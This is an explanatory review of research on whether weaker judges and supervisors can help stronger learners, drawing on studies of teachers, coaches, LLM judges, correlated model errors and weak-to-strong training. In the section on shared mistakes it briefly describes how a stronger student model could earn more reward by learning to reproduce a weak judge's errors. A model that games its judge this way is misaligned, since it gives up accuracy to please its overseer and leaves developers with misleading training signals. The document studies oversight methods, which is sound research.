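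Teachers who knew the right answer to a question also predicted the most common wrong answer about half the time, while teachers who didn't know the right answer did so only about 11% of the time. Sadler and colleagues conclude that knowing the science is necessary for knowing the misconception, but their question format exaggerates the connection. Most teachers who got a question wrong chose the most common wrong answer themselves, and someone who believes an answer is right can't name it as the most common mistake.

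These teachers would mark the melted-wax answer correct every time, even if they knew other topics well. As with peer reviewers, the skill was quite specific, and knowing one concept and its misconceptions did little to help teachers with another. The study doesn't prove that knowing about misconceptions caused the gains, since teachers who know how pupils think may be better in other ways, and all the teachers in the study had volunteered.

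### Star players as coaches

Basketball coaches' records as players and as coaches are both public, so the two skills can be compared. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) used 219 coach-seasons from 1996 to 2003 to compare coaches in the NBA, the top American league, who had never played in it, had played in it, or had been all-stars. A typical former all-star was worth perhaps six places more to a team, in a league of 29, than a coach who had never played in the NBA.

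Better teams might hire more famous coaches, so Goodall and colleagues compared seasons within the same team and adjusted for other influences on results. Teams that hired a former top player also tended to improve more within the first 12 months. This makes a causal effect more plausible, but teams choose when to change coaches and whom to hire, so the evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide. Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Coaches who never played professionally had to impress a team in some other way to get the job, so they may be unusually good at coaching.

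Later research found less of a connection. *The Longitudinal Validity of Performance-Based Promotion in the NBA* (Schleu, Klasmeier and colleagues, 2024) analysed the careers of all 329 NBA coaches up to 2020 and found a noticeable but weak relationship between playing and coaching performance. An earlier study of German football, by some of the same researchers, found no systematic relationship. *The Role of Managers in Team Performance* (Berri, Leeds and colleagues) found that most NBA coaches had no statistically significant effect on their players or teams, which makes it less likely that their playing records had a large effect.

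Even a real effect might not come from better advice. Players may work harder for a coach they admire. Schleu and colleagues expected an advantage of this kind to fade as the coach's fame wore off, but the relationship they found was stable over time. Coaches also choose players and plan tactics, and many qualities that make a great player, such as height and accurate shooting, help little with either.

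### How much knowledge is enough

The advice experiments and the teaching studies conflict less than they seem to. Levari and colleagues compared different people, whose skill at Word Scramble may come from quick recognition that they can't put into words. Metzler and Woessmann compared the same teacher in two subjects, which comes closer to measuring the effect of that teacher knowing more. Even after months of teaching, the effect they found was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a few tips read in the middle of a game might produce a difference too small to notice.

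The studies also differ in how much the advisers and teachers knew. Everyone who gave advice on Word Scramble had played six rounds, and all the German teachers had studied mathematics at university, so those studies don't show what happens when the adviser knows almost nothing. The evidence that advisers need some minimum knowledge comes mainly from the American teachers who believed the wrong answer themselves, and from case studies, reviewed by Baumert and colleagues, in which teaching skill couldn't make up for a poor understanding of the mathematics.

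There is little evidence that knowledge beyond that minimum brings diminishing returns. Baumert and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Monk in which each additional mathematics course a teacher had taken was associated with a smaller gain for pupils than the one before, but nobody had replicated this when they wrote. In a study of American primary schools by Hill and colleagues, pupils' gains rose almost in a straight line with teachers' scores on a test that mixed mathematics with knowledge of how to teach it. Baumert and colleagues also found a straight-line relationship for knowledge of teaching. The weak relationship between playing and coaching could reflect diminishing returns, since every NBA coach knows a lot about basketball, but it could equally be because playing and coaching require different skills.

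Monk also found that teachers' subject training mattered more when their pupils already knew more. If that result holds up, the minimum knowledge a critic needs rises with the student's level, and a critic that knows enough to help a beginner may not know enough to help a strong student. This would limit how much weak critics could help strong models, though it also rests on one unreplicated study.

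The case that diagnosing the learner is a separate skill is stronger, because both the German and the American studies measured something like it directly and found that it predicted learners' progress beyond what subject knowledge predicted. A test of solving ability would not measure this skill. In the problem about multiples of 6 and 10, for example, a critic may know that the answer is 233 without realizing that students tend to say 266. Sadler and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to models by asking the critic for both the right answer and the student's most likely wrong one.

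## Solving and judging compared in language models

Studies of people rarely measure how well the same person solves a problem and judges other answers to it, because few volunteers would do both hundreds of times. This is easier to measure in language models. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o, both solve problems and judge answers to them. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

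Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured its solving ability as the share of correct attempts. It then judged answers from all 15 models without a reference answer, writing out its reasoning before ending with "correct" or "incorrect". Where possible, it judged four right and four wrong answers from each model to each problem. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of the 15 models.

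### Better solvers are usually better judges

Across all the problems combined, judging ability rises almost linearly with solving ability, but the pattern changes among problems of similar difficulty.

On medium problems, which the average model solves 40% to 50% of the time, models that solve more problems also judge answers more accurately. The relationship is nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9, but judging improves only slightly as solving improves. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of the medium mathematics problems and judges answers to them with a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, while a model that solves only about half of them reaches about 0.70.

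On hard mathematics problems, which the average model solves 20% to 30% of the time, extra solving ability stops improving a model's judging. Qwen3-32B solves about 60% of these problems and the older Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judge with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On hard knowledge and language problems, the better solvers are no better as judges at all. Zhou and colleagues think a judge may have to solve hard problems reliably before its verdicts improve. None of the 15 models could, so the experiment can't show whether judging starts to improve again in models that can.

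On the easiest problems, solving scores are clustered near 100%, so they don't show which model is the better judge. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as judges differ by about 0.1. A developer choosing a judge for such problems would have to test judging directly.

Models that are better at solving are usually also newer, larger and better at most other things, so the correlation between solving and judging across models doesn't show that a judge uses its solving ability to reach a verdict. To test that, we need to look at how judges assess individual answers.

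### Solving first and then comparing

Zhou and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare the student's with it. This would explain why judges reject more correct answers as problems get harder, while their true negative rate shows no clear trend. A judge that gets the problem wrong will reject the correct answer, but it will usually also reject a wrong answer that differs from its own.

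The researchers checked this by having another model look for mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning as a judge. On hard problems, the checking model found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. That's a large share, but most of the wrong rejections remain unexplained, unless the checking model missed many mistakes.

Solving and comparing can also make a judge worse than random guessing. On hard language problems, some judges had a balanced accuracy below 0.5. In many of these problems, the student must decide whether a conclusion follows from a text and answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Suppose the right answer is "uncertain" and the judge thinks it is "yes". The judge will reject every student who says "uncertain", so its true positive rate is 0. It will accept students who say "yes" and reject those who say "no", so if the wrong answers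 are evenly split, its true negative rate is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25.

More generally, let s be the judge's chance of solving the problem and a the chance that its answer matches the student's when both are wrong. A judge that only compares answers accepts a correct answer with probability s. It rejects a wrong one if it solves the problem itself, or if it makes a different mistake, which has a total probability of s + (1 − s)(1 − a). If the judge's success doesn't depend on the student's, its balanced accuracy is

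0.5 + [s − a(1 − s)] / 2,

which is above 0.5 only when s is greater than a / (1 + a).

| Kind of problem | Chance that two wrong answers match (a) | Solving ability the judge must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, with wrong answers that never match | 0 | 0% |
| Ten options, with wrong answers chosen at random | 0.11 | 10% |
| Three options, with wrong answers chosen at random | 0.5 | 33% |
| Any, if wrong answers always match | 1 | 50% |

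If wrong answers are random, the judge only has to solve the problem more often than random guessing would. On open-ended problems, even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because it rarely makes the same mistake as the student. Weak judges are therefore fairly promising for mathematics, but much less so for multiple-choice questions.

A judge below the threshold trains the student to prefer wrong answers, because its true positive and true negative rates add up to less than 1. This may not show in its average accuracy. In reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, a judge could improve the student's answers to easy problems but worsen its answers to the hardest ones. Developers could reduce the risk by using open-ended versions of the questions or leaving out those the judge rarely solves.

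### Mistakes that are harder to catch

How well a judge marks depends on the student's ability as well as its own. The earlier example of a falling true negative rate comes from this study. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a rate of 0.68 on mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.17 on answers from Qwen3-32B, which solves hard problems better than the judge does. Harder problems can't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every student got wrong at least once. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. They also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger students, but most judges already accepted the great majority.

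The likely reason is that weak students make mistakes that a judge can see without solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues had a model search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the student, the less common these flaws were. Stronger students tend to make one mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The answer 266 to the problem about multiples of 6 and 10 is an example. Both counts and their sum are correct, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

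This limits how much developers can gain by filtering a strong student's answers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to fairly easy mathematics problems by Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B. Filtering narrowed the smaller model's deficit from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. For the strongest students, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 points.

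GPT-4o was clearly a more useful filter than Qwen2.5-7B for weaker students and medium problems, but it had only a small advantage when the students were strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. So even a judge that is much better at solving problems may not help much when a student's mistakes are hard to see.

Most of the judges were ordinary chatbots from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, both versions of Qwen3, which write much longer working before they answer. They too were better at recognizing correct answers on easier problems and worse at catching the mistakes of stronger students. Unlike the ordinary judges, they also caught more mistakes on easier problems, presumably because they could check more of the students' working. Two related models are too few to show how solving and judging are connected in reasoning models. Today's leading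 models would also solve many of the problems that counted as hard in this study, so the flat part of the relationship might look quite different for them.

### Failing to judge what they can solve

Judges would do better than they do now if they solved the problems themselves and compared answers. Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of the medium mathematics problems. By the formula above, comparing final answers would give it a balanced accuracy of 0.9 if its mistakes never matched the student's, and 0.8 if they always did. Its actual balanced accuracy was about 0.75. The formula makes simplifying assumptions, but the gap suggests that the judge sometimes misjudges solutions to problems it could have solved.

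In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed models two answers to a question, asked which was better, and separately tested whether the models could solve the question themselves. Models that solved more questions also judged better, and Sun and colleagues conclude that judging is "bottlenecked" by solving. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, all the models judged with about 95% accuracy.

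However, the models also misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the questions they could solve, which Sun and colleagues call the solve-to-judge gap. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would be wrong only 50% of the time, so the gap is larger than it sounds. Some of it may be due to luck, since a model that solves a question once won't necessarily solve it again. But the researchers found that models also get worse at solving a question when they are asked to evaluate answers to it.

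They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each question before judging the answers, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. Its average accuracy on four tests of judging rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. This training narrowed the gap more than twice as much as rewarding the verdict alone. The model's judgments apparently hadn't drawn on all of its knowledge before, so a test of solving ability can overestimate how well a model judges without such training.

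Judges do well when the prompt includes the correct answer, but this is weaker evidence for the bottleneck than it might seem. The verdict is the same whether a judge worked out the answer itself or was given it. The result also doesn't show that these judges could have explained the student's mistake.

### How weak is a weak correlation?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, conclude nearly the opposite, that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its solving ability. They tested 11 judges on answers by three other models, one answer at a time. Like the other researchers, they found that models that solved more questions tended to judge better. But they also tested whether each judge was more accurate on the questions it could solve.

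At first, judges seemed much more accurate on questions they could solve themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had solved and 33 on the rest. Lin and colleagues used the F1 score, which rewards accepting correct answers without accepting too many wrong ones. But the questions a judge can solve are mostly ones the students can solve too. All 11 judges were lenient, on average approving between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. A lenient judge will score well on questions that students usually get right, whether or not it can solve them.

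To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation,

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

G is whether the judge solved the question, J is whether its verdict was right, A is whether the student's answer was right, and each r is an ordinary correlation. The result measures how closely solving and judging are correlated after controlling for whether the student's answer was right. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and test, and never above 0.5.

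But a correlation of this size between two yes-or-no outcomes can reflect a substantial difference. Suppose a judge solves 70% of the questions, and its verdict is right on 85% of those and 60% of the others. Ignoring the student's influence, the correlation between solving and judging is only 0.27, even though the judge is far more reliable on questions it can solve. This judge also misjudges 15% of the questions it can solve, which is at the lower end of the gap that Sun and colleagues found. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do, and "largely independent" is too strong a description of the relationship between solving and judging.

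Some of the low correlations are also unreliable. Eleven of the 33 come from GSM8K, a set of primary school mathematics problems that the judges nearly always solve, so these correlations depend on a handful of failures. The MMLU-Pro correlations use 1,400 questions per judge and range from 0.13 to 0.29. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlation rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest, possibly because larger models relied more on their own solutions when judging.

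The remaining disagreement probably has several causes:

- Comparing the average scores of different models can show a strong relationship even when solving a particular question makes little difference to a given judge. Strong models are better at both tasks, for whatever reason.
- A judge that must choose between two answers can't accept both, so leniency doesn't affect its accuracy. Lin and colleagues also argue that such a choice resembles a multiple-choice question, which makes judging more like solving.
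- Lin and colleagues mostly used judges that were stronger than the students. Weaker students make more mistakes that are visible on the surface, and a judge can reject those without solving the question.

The last point matters most for weak feedback models. If a judge needs to solve the problem itself mainly when the student's mistakes are hard to spot, tests on weak students will underestimate how much solving ability it needs to judge strong ones. No experiment has yet varied all three conditions with the same models and questions.

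Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were then above 0.5. An increase was almost inevitable, because a judge that compares answers with its own will usually be right when its own answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that solved more than half of the questions, and it made weaker models judge worse. This suggests that a weak solver should look for faults in the student's reasoning instead of trusting its own result.

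### Shared mistakes

Whether comparing answers works depends heavily on how often the judge and the student make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random mistakes. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random mistakes.

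By the formula above, a match rate of 60% raises the solving ability a comparing judge needs on four-option questions from 25% to 37.5%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes, so developers can benefit from choosing a judge from another company. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This may be because the questions that better models still get wrong are mainly those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

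Kim and colleagues then used a model's own answers as the answer key for marking other models. For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker student gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong, while a stronger one gets all 80 right plus 10 of the other 20. Suppose also that when the judge and a student are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

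| Student | Answers that are correct | Answers that the judge marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the judge | 60 | 72 |
| Exact copy of the judge | 80 | 100 |
| Stronger than the judge | 90 | 86 |

The judge gives the weaker student credit for 12 mistakes that both of them make. It also gives the stronger student credit for 6 shared mistakes, but it marks 10 of that student's correct answers as wrong because it can't answer those questions correctly itself. In the real data, judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

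This is the most worrying result for training a strong model with a weak judge. In the example, the stronger student would get more reward by copying the judge's mistakes, even though this would make it less accurate. It would have to learn to predict those mistakes, but this might be easy for models that already share many of them.

Judges that read the student's working behave differently. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments accepted nearly all of strong students' correct answers, but also most of their wrong ones. Such a judge would overrate a stronger student. The models that Kim and colleagues used as answer keys never saw any working, so they couldn't be persuaded that their own answers were wrong. A weak judge that relies on its own answers may hold back a better student, while one that can be persuaded will let through mistakes it doesn't understand. Neither study trained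 a student, so they don't show which kind of judge does more harm.

### Corrections that judges don't value

Most of these experiments use questions with a single right answer, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied open-ended requests, such as programming problems, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, planting a different kind of error in each version, for a total of 2,000. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became an instruction to delete every account. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. A model then revised each faulty answer once with the feedback and once without.

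With feedback, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, up from 86.3% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it more often preferred the one written without feedback.

That could be reasonable if both revisions fixed the error and the one without feedback was better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other hadn't. For planted errors, the judge chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge could also declare a tie, so not all the other verdicts favoured the faulty answer.

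The figures for real complaints are less reliable. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors.

The researchers suspected that models misjudge the same errors they can't fix. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions, using only planted errors that Qwen3-8B had fixed with feedback but not without it. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix.

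The difference of 15.5 percentage points supports a link between doing and judging in open-ended work. It doesn't establish the cause, because errors that a model can't fix may be harder for anyone to notice. A score of 72.2% is still respectable for a judge that couldn't have corrected the answer alone. Recognizing a correction seems to be easier than finding one, but solving ability still seems to matter.

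The result suggests that judges may be least reliable about the feedback that is most valuable for training. A student model has little to learn from feedback on errors it can already fix alone. When it can't fix an error, a judge with similar abilities may not rate the corrected answer higher, and developers who reward the answer the judge rates highest could end up discouraging the correction.

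### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key, and even experts can't test it quickly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge proposals for AI safety research. The proposals came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

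The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models, including some of the best at general tasks at the time, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank them.

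Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. That would mean it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. If so, part of the problem is the weight given to one criterion, which may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgment.

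The test measures agreement with expert researchers, who may be wrong. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Still, the researchers agreed fairly well on the final pairs, and the models mostly failed to predict their preferences.

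Doing research may already be easier for models than judging research proposals. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The participants designed experiments, and a separate coding model ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best expert attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing power.

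This is the opposite of what you'd expect if checking were easier than doing, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the original TASTE results. It could also run experiments and try something else when one failed, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict what will work without seeing any results. TasteVal also measures success at a given problem, while judging a proposal includes deciding whether the problem is worth solving.

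It may also be possible to teach this kind of judging separately. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested eleven leading models on short descriptions of management research of varying quality and found that they barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did better. These models didn't have to carry out the research, but they may have learned what journals tend to publish as much as what makes research good.

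## Training strong models on weaker models' labels and preferences

Most of these comparisons don't include training a student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones and measured how much the large models learned. They mainly wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so the small models stood in for people.

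### The original experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues took these steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, and the researchers left its mistakes in.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

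They summarized each result as the performance gap recovered,

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where each term is a score on test questions. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4, or 40% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover nothing, and one that lost nothing through the bad labels would recover 100%.

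The models shared GPT-4's general design, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions (on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment), finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred (reward modelling).

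| Task | Gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

The strong students outperformed their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting, even though training rewarded them only for agreeing with the supervisors' labels. The result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use AI feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human preferences would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people.

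The researchers found that a different method helped on each task. On the language questions, they added a "confidence loss", an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when it differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, perhaps because their own predictions are less reliable. In chess, it helped to train models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, each labelling data for the next, but this did little for the language questions and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the preferences, which recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. Some of that text came from people or stronger models,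 though, so the student may have gained more than familiarity with the task.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions and 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

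Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This fits the theoretical explanations, in which a student outperforms its supervisor only because something stops it from copying the supervisor's labels exactly. Burns and colleagues worry that this protection may not hold when the supervisors are human. A model pretrained on human writing should be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but these students were not specifically pretrained to imitate small language models.

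Burns and colleagues' other main caveat is that pretraining may already have covered the tasks. Internet text contains many answers to science questions and arguments about ethics, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the student had already learned. To test this, they used labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to train a model that had been pretrained on images without category labels. The student still did far better than AlexNet. Prior exposure to the task therefore can't fully explain the gains, but it probably makes the language results look better than they would for new kinds of knowledge.

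One of their measurements supports the view that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. They used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier to read answers from the large models' internal activations. It was right 72% of the time on average before any fine-tuning, and 78% after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole models on correct labels gave 82%. Weak labels had therefore made correct answers easier to find in the models' activations, more than was apparent from the models' own answers.

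### How much the student knew beforehand

The performance gap recovered is measured from the supervisor's score, so it counts anything the student could already do beyond that score as a gain from training. Scores reported in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how large this effect can be. On general knowledge questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor scored 52.6%. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% with no training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the untrained student had already "recovered" 78% of the gap.

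Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's own untrained score. By this stricter standard, unfiltered weak labels recovered 87% of what correct labels would have added for this student, but the improvement was only 6.6 percentage points.

They also tried to identify which weak labels to trust. Their "trust function" is a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations as it finishes an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on a test with known answers, applied it to questions without them, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. On the knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight comparisons, better in one and worse in two.

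In chess, the supervisor solved only 6.9% of test puzzles, but the 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% after training on the weak labels that the trust function selected. It solved 39.9% after training on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. About 95% of the selected labels were already correct, and correcting the rest left the student's score almost unchanged, at 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

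The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because random puzzles of the same difficulty with ordinary weak labels gave only 35.9%. With another family of models, OLMo 2, the largest student reached 41.5% with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with correct labels. Someone still has to supply correct answers for a similar task, and the trust functions worked less well when the researchers moved them between formats, such as from multiple choice to chess.

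In mathematics, the filter made little difference. The supervisor solved about 4% of the problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Reinforcement learning with its answers to another set of problems as the target raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on that examination from 18.9% to 26.0%. Filtered answers, about three in ten of which were still wrong, raised the score to 26.6%, and correct answers raised it to 27.4%. Because labels of such different quality produced similar results, the student was probably learning little from their content. Some models improve on mathematics even with random rewards, so results like this are especially hard to interpret.

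If weak labels mainly bring out what a student knows, they should fail with a student that knows too little. Yao and colleagues found this early in pretraining, when roughly the first 15 of 154 versions of one 7-billion-parameter student didn't beat their 1-billion-parameter supervisor. They could predict the outcome better from how easily a linear classifier read the preferences from the student's activations before fine-tuning than from how well the student predicted text. For judgements of harmlessness, the classifier measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in outcome between versions of one model.

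A student's starting point also matters when the task requires reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares students that learn from few examples, from noisy rewards and from substitute rewards that need no answer key. It identifies reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which a model's steps support its final answer, as the best predictor of which students improve on new problems. The variety of a student's answers did not predict improvement. A small Llama model failed under all three kinds of weak supervision, then succeeded after further pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

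### Supervisors with different strengths

In these experiments, the supervisor is usually a smaller version of the student, and it's worse at nearly everything. In practice, a developer may have several supervisors with different strengths, such as an older model, a specialist model and a set of rules. The obvious policy is to rely most on the most accurate one.

Li and Cai's formula, in which a student inherits only the errors it can represent, implies that choosing the more accurate supervisor can be a mistake. Suppose supervisor A has a mean squared error of 3, all of which the student can represent. Supervisor B has an error of 5, but 4 of that comes from patterns the student can't represent. If the student can represent the truth, training on A's labels would leave it with an error of 3, and training on B's would leave it with an error of 1.

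Choosing the most accurate labels can also produce a worse student when the developers average the two supervisors' labels. If the errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate average gives A a weight of 5/8 and B a weight of 3/8. The averaged labels have an error of about 1.9, and a student trained on them has an error of about 1.3, which is worse than with B alone. The best weights for the student are 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, which raise the labels' error to 3 but lower the student's to 0.75.

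These calculations apply only to students that learn linearly, which isn't the case when fine-tuning a whole language model. But Li and Cai cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues which found that gains from weak supervision depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor that errs on different examples from its student can presumably correct it more often. Developers can't choose a supervisor by disagreement alone, though, because one that guesses will also disagree with the student often.

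Combining different kinds of supervisors might help separate good labels from bad ones. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DC-W2S* on reasoning about whether switching off one gene affects another. They wanted to label each reasoning step as correct or incorrect without paying biologists. Some labels came from a language model judge given varying amounts of background information. Others came from having models continue from the step several times and counting how often they reached the right final answer. A step's label counted as reliable if the methods agreed about that step and tended to agree about similar ones.

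Chan and colleagues report that selecting labels this way gave competitive results with fewer labelled steps. However, both kinds of labeller used the true final answer, so all of them could approve a bad argument that happens to reach it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. The result supports combining sources of information more than it supports trusting a group of weak judges.

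### Passing on a way of reasoning

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a weaker model can pass on a better way of thinking about a problem, as well as the answers that labels provide. It trains a small model to contribute to another model's reasoning. Two copies of the small model take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, and one of them gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the other copy, the teacher, when that answer is correct. A larger model then replaces the copy that answers, while the teacher stays the same.

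The teacher needed this special training. On mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 96.9% alone and 93.0% when it shared its reasoning with an untrained teacher of 1.7 billion. A teacher that had learned to solve problems by itself lowered the score further, to 89.8%. With the specially trained teacher, the score was 96.1%. On logical reasoning, the specially trained teacher raised the larger model's score from 81.2% to 82.8%, but that is a difference of two questions out of 128.

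Being better at solving problems did not make the small model a better partner, and may have made it a worse one. This is some of the most direct evidence that helping is a separate skill from solving, although it comes from only one training run of each kind.

The gains were larger on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which models infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A trained teacher raised one larger model's accuracy from 78.1% to 81.6%, and raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, by 11.5 percentage points. Some of Kimi's improvement may have come from the procedure, which made it stop reasoning and give an answer. On its own, it had to do this without being told. Liang and colleagues never changed the larger models' parameters, so they show that a weaker model can help a stronger one during a task, but not that the stronger one is better afterwards.

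### Weak models as judges of preference

Developers ask a model which of two answers is better more often than they ask it for the right answer. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) found that a tiny model could replace people in making these comparisons. This result is unexpected, given how poorly Burns and colleagues' student models did at reward modelling.

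In one study, researchers trained a judge with 125 million parameters, a thousandth the size of many leading models of the time, on human comparisons of chatbot answers. They then had it choose the better answer in other pairs. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters learned from its choices by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using a reward model. Other students learned from people's choices between the same answers. A large, separate reward model scored the judge's students about as highly as those trained on people's choices, or higher. When GPT-4 compared the two groups' answers to 100 prompts, each group won about half the time.

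Larger judges, with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, gave nearly the same results. GPT-4 did no better as a judge, but it had only instructions, while the smaller judges had trained on the human comparisons. This suggests that training a judge on the kind of preference it will assess can make up for much weaker general ability.

The tiny judge's choices matched people's only 60.6% of the time, so the students' strong results are surprising. Tao and Li's explanation is that human preferences are unreliable too. Where the two differed, the separate reward model's choice matched the weak judge's in 44.3% of cases. Most of these differences also involved answers of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm.

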